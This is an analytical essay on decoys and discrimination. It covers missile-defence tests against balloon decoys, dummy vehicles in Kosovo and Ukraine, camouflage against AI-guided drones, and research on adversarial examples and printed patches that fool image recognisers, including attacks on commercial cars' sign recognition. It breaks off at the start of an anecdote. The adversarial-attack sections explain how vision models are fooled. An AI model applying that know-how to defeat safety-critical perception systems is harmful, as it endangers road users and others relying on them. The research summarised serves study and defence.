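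A balloon six times as bright as the warhead is easy to recognise even with a poor sensor. Suppose the brightness readings are typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the kill vehicle is programmed to treat the brighter object as the balloon. It would still choose correctly about 97% of the time. If the balloon were as bright as the warhead, the kill vehicle would choose correctly half the time, even with perfect brightness readings.

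The kill vehicle also received information before each flight about how the objects would look. In the first intercept test, it detected the balloon before it detected the warhead and identified the balloon from its appearance alone, without needing to compare the two.

In July 2000, during the third intercept test, the large balloon failed to inflate properly. When he heard, Ronald Kadish, the head of the programme, said on camera, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," and added that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so the test did not show how serious the problem was. A real attacker would change the decoys on purpose, and no launch crew would warn the defence.

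The Pentagon added the two small balloons in March 2002. Before the test, Boese interviewed two former senior Clinton administration officials for *Next U.S. Missile Defense Test To Have Three Decoys*. Jacques Gansler, who had headed acquisition, said the new balloons would make discrimination more complex for both the radar and the interceptor. Philip Coyle, who had led the Pentagon's test office, called them a step forward but "unsophisticated", and said the programme still had "a long way to go".

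Gansler was right that the kill vehicle had more objects to examine. Wright and Gronlund argued that this did not make the warhead harder to pick out, because each new balloon was much dimmer than the warhead and the old balloon was much brighter. They added that easy decoys might be appropriate at such an early stage.

Other test conditions also helped the defence. Its operators knew the time of day and the flight paths, which affect how bright an object looks. The kill vehicle and the target approached each other at as little as half the speed expected in a real attack, which gave the sensor more time. According to Wright's reconstruction of the July 2001 test, the warhead, balloon and rocket stage were lined up along the kill vehicle's line of sight, so all three stayed in view until late in the approach. Seen from another angle, they would have been too far apart for the sensor to view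 together in the last 70 seconds. Wright had details of the arrangement for this test only.

Warheads from a country like North Korea might also tumble, by design or by accident, and a tumbling warhead flickers. The Pentagon had planned to fly a tumbling mock warhead in 2001 and 2002 but still hadn't done so by January 2019.

### What the hits are evidence of

In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency, which had taken over the programme, began to classify the details of its targets and decoys. This is reasonable, because an attacker who knew which differences the kill vehicle looked for could try to remove them. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether the decoys became harder to tell from warheads. For the later tests, Wright relied on videos released by the agency and Raytheon and on a few official reports.

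Wright's list contains 18 intercept tests from 1999 through 2018. The agency counts ten as successes. Wright counts nine, excluding a 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow and did not destroy the warhead. Seven of those nine tests had decoys in flight. The other two were a 2007 test in which the agency flew no decoys and a 2008 test in which the decoys failed to deploy.

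Five of the seven successes with decoys took place by October 2002. The United States began to field the system in 2004, and no interceptor hit a target accompanied by decoys again until 2014. Wright believes two decoys flew in that test. The agency's report to Congress rated the test's discrimination task near the minimum level of difficulty.

The eight complete failures provide just as little evidence about discrimination. Wright attributes them to problems with interceptors, kill vehicles or sensors, and none to a kill vehicle homing in on a decoy. An excellent discriminator would produce that record, but so would a mediocre one tested only against balloons several times brighter or dimmer than the warhead.

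On 30 May 2017 the system destroyed an ICBM-class target for the first time. The target carried simple countermeasures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance* (reviewed January 2025). Wright concluded from the agency's video that there was one decoy, much dimmer than the warhead, and a brighter rocket stage. The warhead was spinning steadily, so its brightness did not fluctuate.

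A week later, the Pentagon's test office changed its assessment of the system from a "limited capability" against simple missiles to a "demonstrated capability" against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The target's longer range was an advance because the interceptor had to handle a faster engagement. The test's evidence about discrimination came from one more decoy that looked different from the warhead.

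In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one target for the first time, as it would in a real attack, and reported success. In December 2023 it intercepted a shorter-range target. The Arms Control Association gives the total as 12 successes in 21 tests. The successes match the agency's ten through 2018 plus these two, but adding these two to Wright's list gives only 20 tests. The 2019 and 2023 tests showed progress with interceptors, but neither result by itself indicates how well the system would handle decoys that resembled the warhead.

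The Missile Defense Agency's undated web page *Test and Targets* describes the test targets and countermeasures as "threat-representative" and says that each round of testing is more realistic than the last. The agency also uses flight tests to check computer models, which it then uses to simulate attacks that it couldn't afford to fly.

James Syring, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, told senators in 2013 that the agency tested the system in "a controlled, scripted environment" because each test took so much time and money. With so few flights, simulation is the only practical way to examine many kinds of attack. But a simulated decoy looks the way the simulation's designers expect. If no flight has included a balloon that closely resembles the warhead, nobody can check the simulation's predictions about such a balloon against a real encounter.

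Wright concluded that the tests through 2018 did not demonstrate that the system could pick out a warhead in a real attack. His conclusion is well supported, even allowing for his organisation's long opposition to the system. It is narrower than the claim that the system would fail. The tests are good evidence that a kill vehicle can hit a warhead it has identified, at least some of the time, but they leave open whether the system could identify one in a real attack.

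### The Pentagon test office in 2025

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses weapons separately from the agencies that develop them. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its public assessment for fiscal year 2025, repeats the 2017 judgement about a "small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures", and makes it conditional on the support of all the system's sensors.

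The assessment doesn't define "simple" or say how many missiles count as a small number. If "simple" covers only the balloons flown so far, the judgement fits the test record and is compatible with most of the critics' claims. No publicly described flight supports extending it to a warhead hidden in one of many similar balloons. A classified version, due in February 2026, may be more specific.

The same office has warned since fiscal 2021 that opponents develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets and computer models to represent them. It also says that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations have included too little variety in countermeasures, and that the agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability rather than to resemble an attack.

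Its findings also weaken the agency's case for relying on simulation. Independent reviewers have approved more of the models than before, but significant gaps remain. In fiscal 2024 the agency stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole defence system, and did not restore the money the following year. The office says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a simulation.

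It lists no live intercept by Ground-based Midcourse Defense in fiscal 2025. In June 2025 the new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and transmitted its data, and the system then simulated an interception. This tested the radar and its communications, but no kill vehicle had to distinguish a target from other real objects in space.

The regional defences gained experience against a real opponent that year. Navy ships and THAAD, an American system that intercepts missiles near the end of their flight, helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles. The Missile Defense Agency analysed how its systems performed in real events and used the results to improve software and identify features to add to the test programme. Such data are valuable because the enemy chose the missiles and the timing. But they come from different interceptors, and from missiles with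 shorter ranges than those Ground-based Midcourse Defense has to stop.

The office recommends that the agency use "parametric" targets, whose properties testers can vary step by step, in its own tests, including ground tests. In the earlier example of a sensor whose readings are typically wrong by a factor of two, the chance of choosing correctly between a warhead and a balloon is 97% when the balloon is six times as bright, 87% at three times, 76% at twice and 50% when they are equally bright. A test at six times the brightness gives only the first of these figures, whereas a series of tests with a variable balloon would show how quickly performance declines and how close a match the attacker needs.

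An opponent could still vary something the testers held constant, such as the warhead's own appearance, but a series of this kind would be more informative than repeated flights with a balloon that the kill vehicle is already known to recognise.

The office rejected a version of the agency's test plan in December 2024 because it lacked resources for future flights. The agency has since received money to replace one of the ships it needs for flight tests and part of the money for a second, which resolved one of the main objections. The first ships under this plan should be fully ready in fiscal 2030 and 2031.

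The Pentagon began planning and developing Golden Dome in fiscal 2025, and intends to include parts of the existing system in it. That year the Missile Defense Agency also started to reorganise its test schedule so that it could fly more often, changing many planned tests and adding others. The Pentagon's test office urged the agency to work within the Pentagon to secure resources for these more frequent and demanding tests, and said it would review the changes during fiscal 2026.

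## Dummy tanks and launchers, from Kosovo to Ukraine

After a missile-defence flight test, the engineers know which object was the warhead, but an air force that bombs what looks like a tank has to work out afterwards whether it was one, often from the same kind of pictures the pilot had. A good dummy can therefore fool both the pilot and the people who check his claim. NATO had this problem in Kosovo in 1999. Both sides in Ukraine have it now, and they use software to help examine the images.

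### What pilots could see over Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. Most crews stayed at around 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles. People, rather than an automated discriminator, had to tell real targets from decoys, and they had little detail to go on. The naked eye can separate points about a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is 1.3 metres at that distance. A tank seen from straight above is about five times that long and less than three times that wide. Binoculars and targeting cameras show more, but pilots usually looked at an angle, which put them further from the target. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72% of the time.

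The Yugoslav army hid its tanks under trees and between buildings, stopped driving in the open, and put out dummies. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reported on fake guns and painted roads, and *The Times* of London wrote about dummy roads, bridges and soldiers.

Hiding the real tanks makes the dummies more effective. Suppose an army has 100 tanks and 50 dummies, and that pilots attack 90% of the tanks they see and 20% of the dummies. If all of them are in the open, the pilots attack 90 tanks and 10 dummies, so a tenth of the attacks are wasted. If the army hides 90 of the tanks, the same pilots attack 9 tanks and 10 dummies, and more than half the attacks are wasted.

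Aircrews also misidentified targets when no dummies were involved. NATO's survey team thought it likely that they had mistaken some lorries, and even civilian vehicles, for tanks or armoured carriers. One attack on a road near Djakovica killed 73 civilians.

### Four counts of the same losses

| Who counted | What the figure covers | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
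| Pentagon, June 1999 | Provisional estimate of weapons destroyed | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | Losses it admitted | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | Strikes confirmed by a second source | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | Wrecks that a NATO team found | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Yugoslav figures deserve little trust because they came from a general who also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft. The serious disagreement is between the figures in the last two rows.

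For the NATO count, about 200 people spent nine weeks checking 1,955 reports in which aircrew claimed to have hit a mobile target. They accepted a claim if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite picture or a forward air controller. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by Rebecca Grant, a consultant to the Air Force on the campaign, calls the method conservative and says the team rejected nearly half the reports.

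*Newsweek* used a draft report by the team that had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter in July 1999. Its count of 14 wrecked tanks left out 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air and which NATO included in its 93, so the fair comparison is 26 with 93. According to *The Independent*, NATO reached 93 from 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns by adding 67 strikes supported by other sources to the 26 wrecks the team had found. Of the remaining claims, 19 were duplicates, 60 could not be confirmed, and nine were strikes on decoys.

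The argument is about the 67. Stephen Aubin of the Air Force Association replied in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) that the Yugoslavs had taken away everything they could repair. The team reached some sites three months after the strike, and its deputy leader said that its job was "not to account for successful strikes" but to examine the equipment that remained.

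John Barry, one of the two *Newsweek* reporters, answered in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that the team had looked for drag marks and found none, and had found no debris in the craters. He said the army had no heavy lifting gear in Kosovo. Grant says it brought in about a hundred heavy transporters, and NATO had video of vehicles leaving under tarpaulins. The video proves that some vehicles were removed, but not that removal accounts for 67 missing wrecks.

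Barry also challenged how NATO had confirmed the strikes. Of those it accepted, 55% had only one source besides the crew's report. In just over four out of ten of these cases, or more than a fifth of all accepted strikes, that source was a flash recorded by a missile-warning satellite. Aubin replied in the same pages that whenever there was only one additional source, it was strong enough to remove all doubt. This is hard to believe of a satellite flash, because a bomb usually makes the same flash whether it lands on a tank, a dummy or a field.

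Barry and Aubin also disagreed about how NATO reached its count of 93 tank kills. Barry suspected that it had relabelled 16 repeated hits as separate kills. Aubin said it had added 26 wrecks to 77 confirmed strikes and subtracted ten that were counted twice, and the breakdown in *The Independent* fits his explanation. Their figures for precision weapons can't describe the same strikes. Barry wrote that only 40 of the 956 munitions used against tanks were precision weapons, while Aubin credited precision weapons with 81.7% of the tank kills, or about 76 of them.

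Counting the surviving tanks doesn't settle how many were lost. Fisk reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had estimated that there were 350 in Kosovo, which is consistent with either 14 or 93 losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* gives the Pentagon's June figure of 122 tanks as 41% of the total, which implies a starting total of only about 300 and at most 50 losses. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show 1,025 tanks in January 1999 and 1,016 a year later. That drop of nine is less than the number of wrecked tanks NATO found, so either the declarations were incomplete or the army had replaced some losses.

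Twenty-six is a reliable minimum for the number of tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed. The figure of 93 may be right as a count of strikes if most of the damaged vehicles drove or rolled away, but much of the evidence for it would look the same for a damaged tank and a destroyed dummy.

### How a dummy hides the mistake it causes

NATO recorded hits on 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, or about 2%. That count includes only the decoys that assessors recognised, so it may understate how often pilots were fooled. If assessors recognised half of the decoys that were hit, pilots had hit 50. If they recognised one in ten, pilots had hit 250, and up to 225 of those could be among the vehicles in NATO's totals. The published figures don't show which is closer. *Newsweek*, as quoted in The Irish Times, wrote that the bombs had blown up "hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys", without saying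 how many were decoys.

Checking a target again normally works because the second look is better than the first, or at least different. But a dummy built to resemble a tank from above will also resemble one in a photograph taken from above an hour later. The pilot and the analyst then make the same mistake, and the analyst's agreement looks like confirmation.

The artillery count was probably the most exposed to this error, because a pit with a pipe sticking out of it is about the cheapest dummy an army can make. According to Barry, pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, and NATO's intelligence centre thought they could have struck at most 341. The ground team left these positions out because nobody could confirm that they had contained guns. NATO still confirmed 389 strikes, and Aubin's printed reply didn't address the point.

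An undetected error also spoils later attempts to improve the discriminator, because engineers use pictures of confirmed targets as reference data. If some of those pictures show dummies, the next version will classify dummies as tanks with more confidence.

### Wooden launchers and cruise missiles

In August 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of its Western rocket launchers, which included the American HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that can hit targets 50 miles away. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the decoys.

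The newspaper had seen photographs of the copies, but the evidence for their effect is thinner. An anonymous senior Ukrainian official said they had drawn at least ten Kalibr missiles in a few weeks. Ukraine was well placed to count the missiles that hit its dummies, but it also had a strong motive to exaggerate the number.

Russia's damage claims give some indirect evidence that the dummies worked. The United States had supplied 16 HIMARS launchers and said all were accounted for, but an American diplomat remarked that Russia had claimed to have hit more than had been sent. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought the dummies might explain this, though boasting would too. If Russian commanders believed the claims, they could have found some of the errors by comparing the claims with the number of launchers delivered. That check doesn't depend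 on pictures, so a more realistic dummy can't defeat it.

### Tyres, stripes and image matching

In 2023 satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings. DroneXL (2024) passed on a report that Tu-95 bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing. By then Ukraine was using cruise missiles with image-matching seekers, which compare an infrared picture of the target with pictures stored before launch.

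The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation of why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She was speaking of vision models in general and did not describe any missile that had missed. The War Zone called the tyres' effectiveness unknown when they first appeared, and it remains unknown.

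Twenty tyres a metre across would cover about 16 square metres, roughly a tenth of one wing of a Tu-95. A seeker that compared images point by point would find most of the wing unchanged. If the tyres work, it is probably because they break up the outline and heat pattern that the software relies on, which is a form of anti-simulation. Russia also used simulation, painting silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. A missile that rejects the disguised bomber may accept a painted one.

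Moore's main complaint was that retraining is slow. If retraining a model takes six months and the opponent puts something other than tyres on the wings the day after it finishes, the work gains very little. Suppose the opponent needs a week to change the disguise after each update. The software would then work about 4% of the time with six months of retraining, and 88% of the time if retraining took one day.

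The same race between disguise and recognition began on the roads of occupied Ukraine in 2026. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian lorries painted in black and white stripes to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. The Hornet's software can flag targets for an operator, who selects one, and the drone then completes the attack alone. In a statement also carried by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said the stripes make the lorries unlike the pictures the software learned from. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until engineers had retrained the software on thousands of new pictures. Photographs soon showed a lorry with swirls instead of stripes.

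Loosening the software's definition of a lorry would help against paint, but it could also lead the software to accept civilian vehicles as targets. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses should not go on to accept school buses. Narrowing the definition to prevent this makes real targets easier to disguise.

All of this is expert opinion about how such software behaves. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, said only that both sides keep adapting. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article that draws on the *Telegraph*, reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. That total doesn't show whether striped lorries fared better than plain ones.

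### Drones that look for targets themselves

A drone that finds its own targets has no operator to notice that a tank is made of plywood. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that such drones are still a small share of the millions in use and that nobody has reliable numbers. The clearest example is Russia's V2U. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in recovered V2Us, and those recovered in late 2025 no longer had the radio equipment an operator would need.

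In November 2026 UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported that pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns stood beside the highways. The trucks imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones, probably to draw attacks from Hornets. Photographs show that the dummies exist, but UNN says there is no reliable data on whether they work. Nobody appears to have published a count of autonomous drones that attacked dummies or flew past disguised vehicles.

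The Ukrainian side says a person authorises every strike. A striped lorry may escape if the software never flags it, even though a person would see through the paint at once. To draw a strike, a mannequin has to fool the software and then the person.

How good a dummy needs to be depends on the price of the weapon used against it. RFE/RL gives the Hornet drone's reported price as $6,000, and Vesti.bg gives about $4,600. Suppose a dummy pickup costs $1,500 to set up and half of the dummies draw one drone each. Both figures are assumptions because neither is public. Ukraine then loses $2 worth of drones for every dollar Russia spends on dummies, or about $1.50 at the lower drone price. If fewer than a quarter of the dummies draw a drone (about a third at the lower price), Russia spends more on dummies than Ukraine loses in drones. This comparison leaves out the lorry that the drone would otherwise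 have hit, and protecting that lorry is often the better reason for putting out a dummy.

The calculation is very different when the weapon is a cruise missile. *The Washington Post* gave no price for a Kalibr missile or a wooden launcher, but if they cost, say, $1 million and $10,000, the dummies would pay for themselves even if only one in a hundred drew a missile.

### Decoys in the air

Ukraine uses the same economics against Russian air defences. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* cites a CNN report from July 2026 in which a Ukrainian commander described launching large groups of drones and said hundreds had been decoys. "Some are empty, some carry a combat load," he said. Ukraine also has jet-powered decoys that look like cruise or ballistic missiles on radar. The defenders use up interceptors and reveal their radars each time they switch them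 on. These are the commander's claims, and nobody has independently counted the interceptors.

Mixing armed and empty drones of the same type works like using balloon decoys in missile defence, but costs much less. A defender who recognises the type still doesn't know whether a particular drone carries a warhead. Suppose one in ten is armed and would do $500,000 of damage if it got through. The expected damage is then $50,000 per drone, so an interceptor that always hits is worth firing only if it costs less than that. The defender has to shoot at almost everything if the attacker arms a larger share, and can let some drones through if the share is smaller. To choose, the defender has to know the share, which the attacker can change every night.

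### What a better dummy costs

Wood reflects little radar, so a radar would expose a purely wooden launcher. Three metal triangles joined into a corner with 30 cm edges send back an echo equivalent to about 38 square metres at a wavelength of 3 cm, comparable to that of a large vehicle. Fooling a radar that measures only the strength of the echo therefore adds a few dollars to the price of a dummy. A radar that can separate points 15 cm apart is harder to fool, because it would show the corner as a single bright spot, whereas a real launcher has a row of them. The maker then needs to put metal in the right places or use a scrapped lorry.

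Heat cameras are more useful against disguise than against dummies. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* repeats the view that paint may make little difference to them. The Ukrainian publication Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, adds that an operator using one might not notice the painted stripes. Keeping a dummy's 2-square-metre engine cover 10 degrees warmer than the surrounding air takes about 200 to 300 watts on a still night. A third of a litre of diesel can supply that for twelve hours. The fuel costs almost nothing, but someone has to refill the heater in every dummy every day.

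When an attacker combines visible-light, heat and radar sensors, the decoy maker has to imitate the target on all three in the same place. The added cost is still small compared with the price of a cruise missile, though perhaps not compared with that of a $6,000 drone.

An enemy who watches for longer forces the deceiver to imitate behaviour as well as appearance. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would fool nobody without the right signature and a "pattern of life", meaning the comings and goings around a real aircraft. A real launcher drives, fires, reloads and leaves tracks. To imitate that, an army needs the vehicles, fuel and soldiers that the dummy was meant to save. Some signs of life take few resources to fake, however. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first mission at a command post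 in Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because the Russians were listening.

Waiting also gives a real launcher time to leave. If launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, a drone that watches for 30 minutes before calling in a strike will lose 39% of the real launchers it finds. In Kosovo the delay between seeing a vehicle and attacking it was often long enough for the vehicle to move. Waiting works better against equipment that has to stay put. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a Russian dummy launcher left in plain view near well-hidden real equipment, so a crew that recognised the dummy had good reason to keep searching nearby.

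## Image recognisers facing altered and disguised objects

The Russian crews who painted stripes on their lorries probably never saw the software they were trying to confuse. By contrast, researchers who can examine an image recogniser, a classifier for pictures, can often make it fail with a change too small for a person to notice. The same recogniser may tolerate much stronger random noise. The gap between the deliberate change that fools it and the random noise it tolerates grows with the number of measurements, as in the first section's example with a hundred, and a picture contains far more than that.

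### Why a chosen change does more than a random one

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. Each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully bright). A very simple recogniser multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a high score means "tank".

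An attacker changes each of an image's 150,528 values by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If the weights all have size 0.01 and every change follows the sign of its weight, the changes all push the score the same way and move it by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel. The typical movement then grows only with the square root of the number of values, so it is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015, which is 1/388 of the movement with chosen signs.

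If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a tank, the chosen change lowers the recogniser's certainty from 95% to 5%, while the random one typically moves it to 94.9% or 95.1%. To match the chosen change, random noise would need about 388 steps per value, but there are only 255 between dark and fully bright. More tests with random noise wouldn't uncover the problem by luck either, because the chance that random one-step changes lower the score by even 0.1 is about one in 40 billion.

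Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported this weakness in deep networks, which pass a picture through many layers of such weighted sums with simple non-linear steps in between. They asked how a network that does well on new pictures could fail on altered ones that look the same. They tentatively suggested that the altered pictures are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, although one lies close to virtually every picture in the set. Researchers now call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

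In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks can be fooled mainly because they behave too much like the simple sum above. Their attack calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel value (the gradient), then moves every value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the error. They also thought that linearity explained why a change designed for one network often fools another, which matters to an attacker who can't get the target's software.

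The attack works on deep networks, so the effects of many small changes also add up there. But unlike the fixed weights of a linear model, a deep network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that works at first may soon stop working. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of 63 to 69% on a large public image collection for changes of between 2 and 32 steps per value. If the network were linear, a sixteenfold larger change should raise the error rate much more than that. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' exact behaviour along straight lines between pictures and found more non-linearity in the attack's direction than in a random one. Linearity is therefore at best part of the explanation. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

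### Printed patches seen from the air

An attacker facing a real camera can't adjust every pixel of its picture, but he can attach a printed pattern, called a patch, to the object. The patch changes few pixels but can change each of them a lot. The attacker designs it on his own computer, usually by averaging its effect over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions so that it doesn't depend on one exact view.

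In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals two metres across for vehicle roofs. At the resolution they assumed, 5.6 cm of ground per pixel, such a decal is only about 36 pixels wide and covers some 3,800 values. To move the score in the linear example by 5.9, the attacker has to change each of those values by about 39 steps instead of one. Anyone would notice the decal, but a printer can produce it. With the camera twice as high, the decal covers a quarter as many pixels and each value has to change by 157 steps. At three times the height, each would have to change by more than 255 steps, which is impossible. This calculation overstates the attacker's difficulty, because the vehicle also shrinks in the picture and contributes less to the score.

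The simulated tests show a similar decline. Against one network, with the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it succeeded in 29% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of the vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees.

Shrestha and his co-authors also measured how much weaker the attack becomes when one printable pattern has to work on every vehicle. A pattern fitted to a single picture, with no limit on its colours, made the network miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A printable pattern for all vehicles made it miss 3%. Published pictures in which a whole vehicle vanishes from the network's output may therefore overstate what a real decal can do. Some of the apparent success also comes from having any decal on the roof, whatever its pattern. One detector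 missed 5.3% of vehicles carrying the designed decal and 4.9% of those carrying a comparison decal of the same size.

For a physical test, the researchers put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed 24 pairs, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs the camera's equivalent height was within the simulated range. None of those attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted by the simulation. The 21 pairs also came from only seven separate poses. If photographs of the same pose succeed or fail together, a decal that works 12.1% of the time would still fail in all seven poses 41% of the time. The other three pairs were taken from closer in. In two of them the recogniser found the vehicle without the decal, and in one of those two it missed the vehicle with the decal on.

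Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report stronger effects on full-sized cars, with cameras about 40 metres up on a building and 60 metres up on a drone. In their digital tests, patterned strips on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. When the patterns were printed and viewed from 40 metres, the roof patches worked better, reducing confidence by 66 to 80%, compared with 25 to 57% for the strips. This is probably because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips have to lie in the right place around it. The caption of these physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

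A patch can lower a detector's confidence without making it miss the car. If the detector starts at 0.9 and reports everything above 0.5, the patch has to remove at least 44% of its confidence to hide the car. At 60 metres, one roof patch left 21% of the original confidence, which would be low enough. Another left 75%, so the detector would still report the car.

### Distance and angle at close range

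Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, give the most detailed recent measurements. They printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures of each scene from different positions. They had full access to the recogniser and counted an attack as successful only when the recogniser gave the wrong label they had chosen. They also tried the usual shortcut of pasting the pattern into a picture by computer, then stretching or rotating it to imitate a new view.

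| Distance | Angle away from head-on | Success of the printed patch | Success predicted by pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |
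| All pictures | | 45.3% | 51.7% |

The shortcut is only 6.4 points too high on average, but it predicts 60% success for close, slanted views in which the real patch almost never worked, and it underestimates the danger beyond three metres. Success doesn't fall steadily with angle. The highest figure in the table is for slanted views at one to three metres, though with only seven objects, one or two easy ones could explain this result.

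Tests of patches that hide people have also had mixed results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test of 30 printed patches, photographed 540 times with a phone under varied lighting and angles. The detector's average precision, a score that counts both misses and false alarms, was 60% close up and 85% at nine metres. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) presents a method meant to keep patches effective as their scale changes, but states that even the best patches remain sensitive to lighting, pose and position. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports "relatively stable" attacks after 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle.

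Each patch works under a different range of conditions, so these results conflict less than they seem to. An attacker who can choose where the camera will see his object needs a patch that works from only one view, while hiding from a circling drone requires one that works from nearly every view.

### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Most of these researchers attacked networks they could examine. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on cars whose software they could not see. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three methods for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs, using two public networks to design the patterns. They drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 mph in bright sunshine, three times for each combination.

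Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public network, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, and both hid stop signs from the same car, which still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attacker had not examined. Each combination was run only three times, which is too few to say much about any one of them, since an attack that works 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. But 84 failures in 90 runs are good evidence that these attacks rarely carry over to commercial cars.

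Wang and colleagues found one likely reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to fool it at every moment when it might recognise the sign. If there are ten independent moments and the patch works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign on only 35% of approaches. Memory makes a fake sign more effective, because the car has to be fooled only once. Over the same ten moments, a fake that works only 10% of the time at each would register on 65% of approaches.

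Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car stored nothing in this test and still recognised every altered stop sign. The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 at 30 mph, so the test cars had far more chances to recognise each sign than they would have had at the higher speed.

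### Eight Marines and a robot

The attackers in these experiments kept the object recognisable to people and used a lot of computing to find the right pattern. A group of US Marines did neither when they fooled a robot built to detect people approaching a squad. Phil Root, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described the robot to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, who tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

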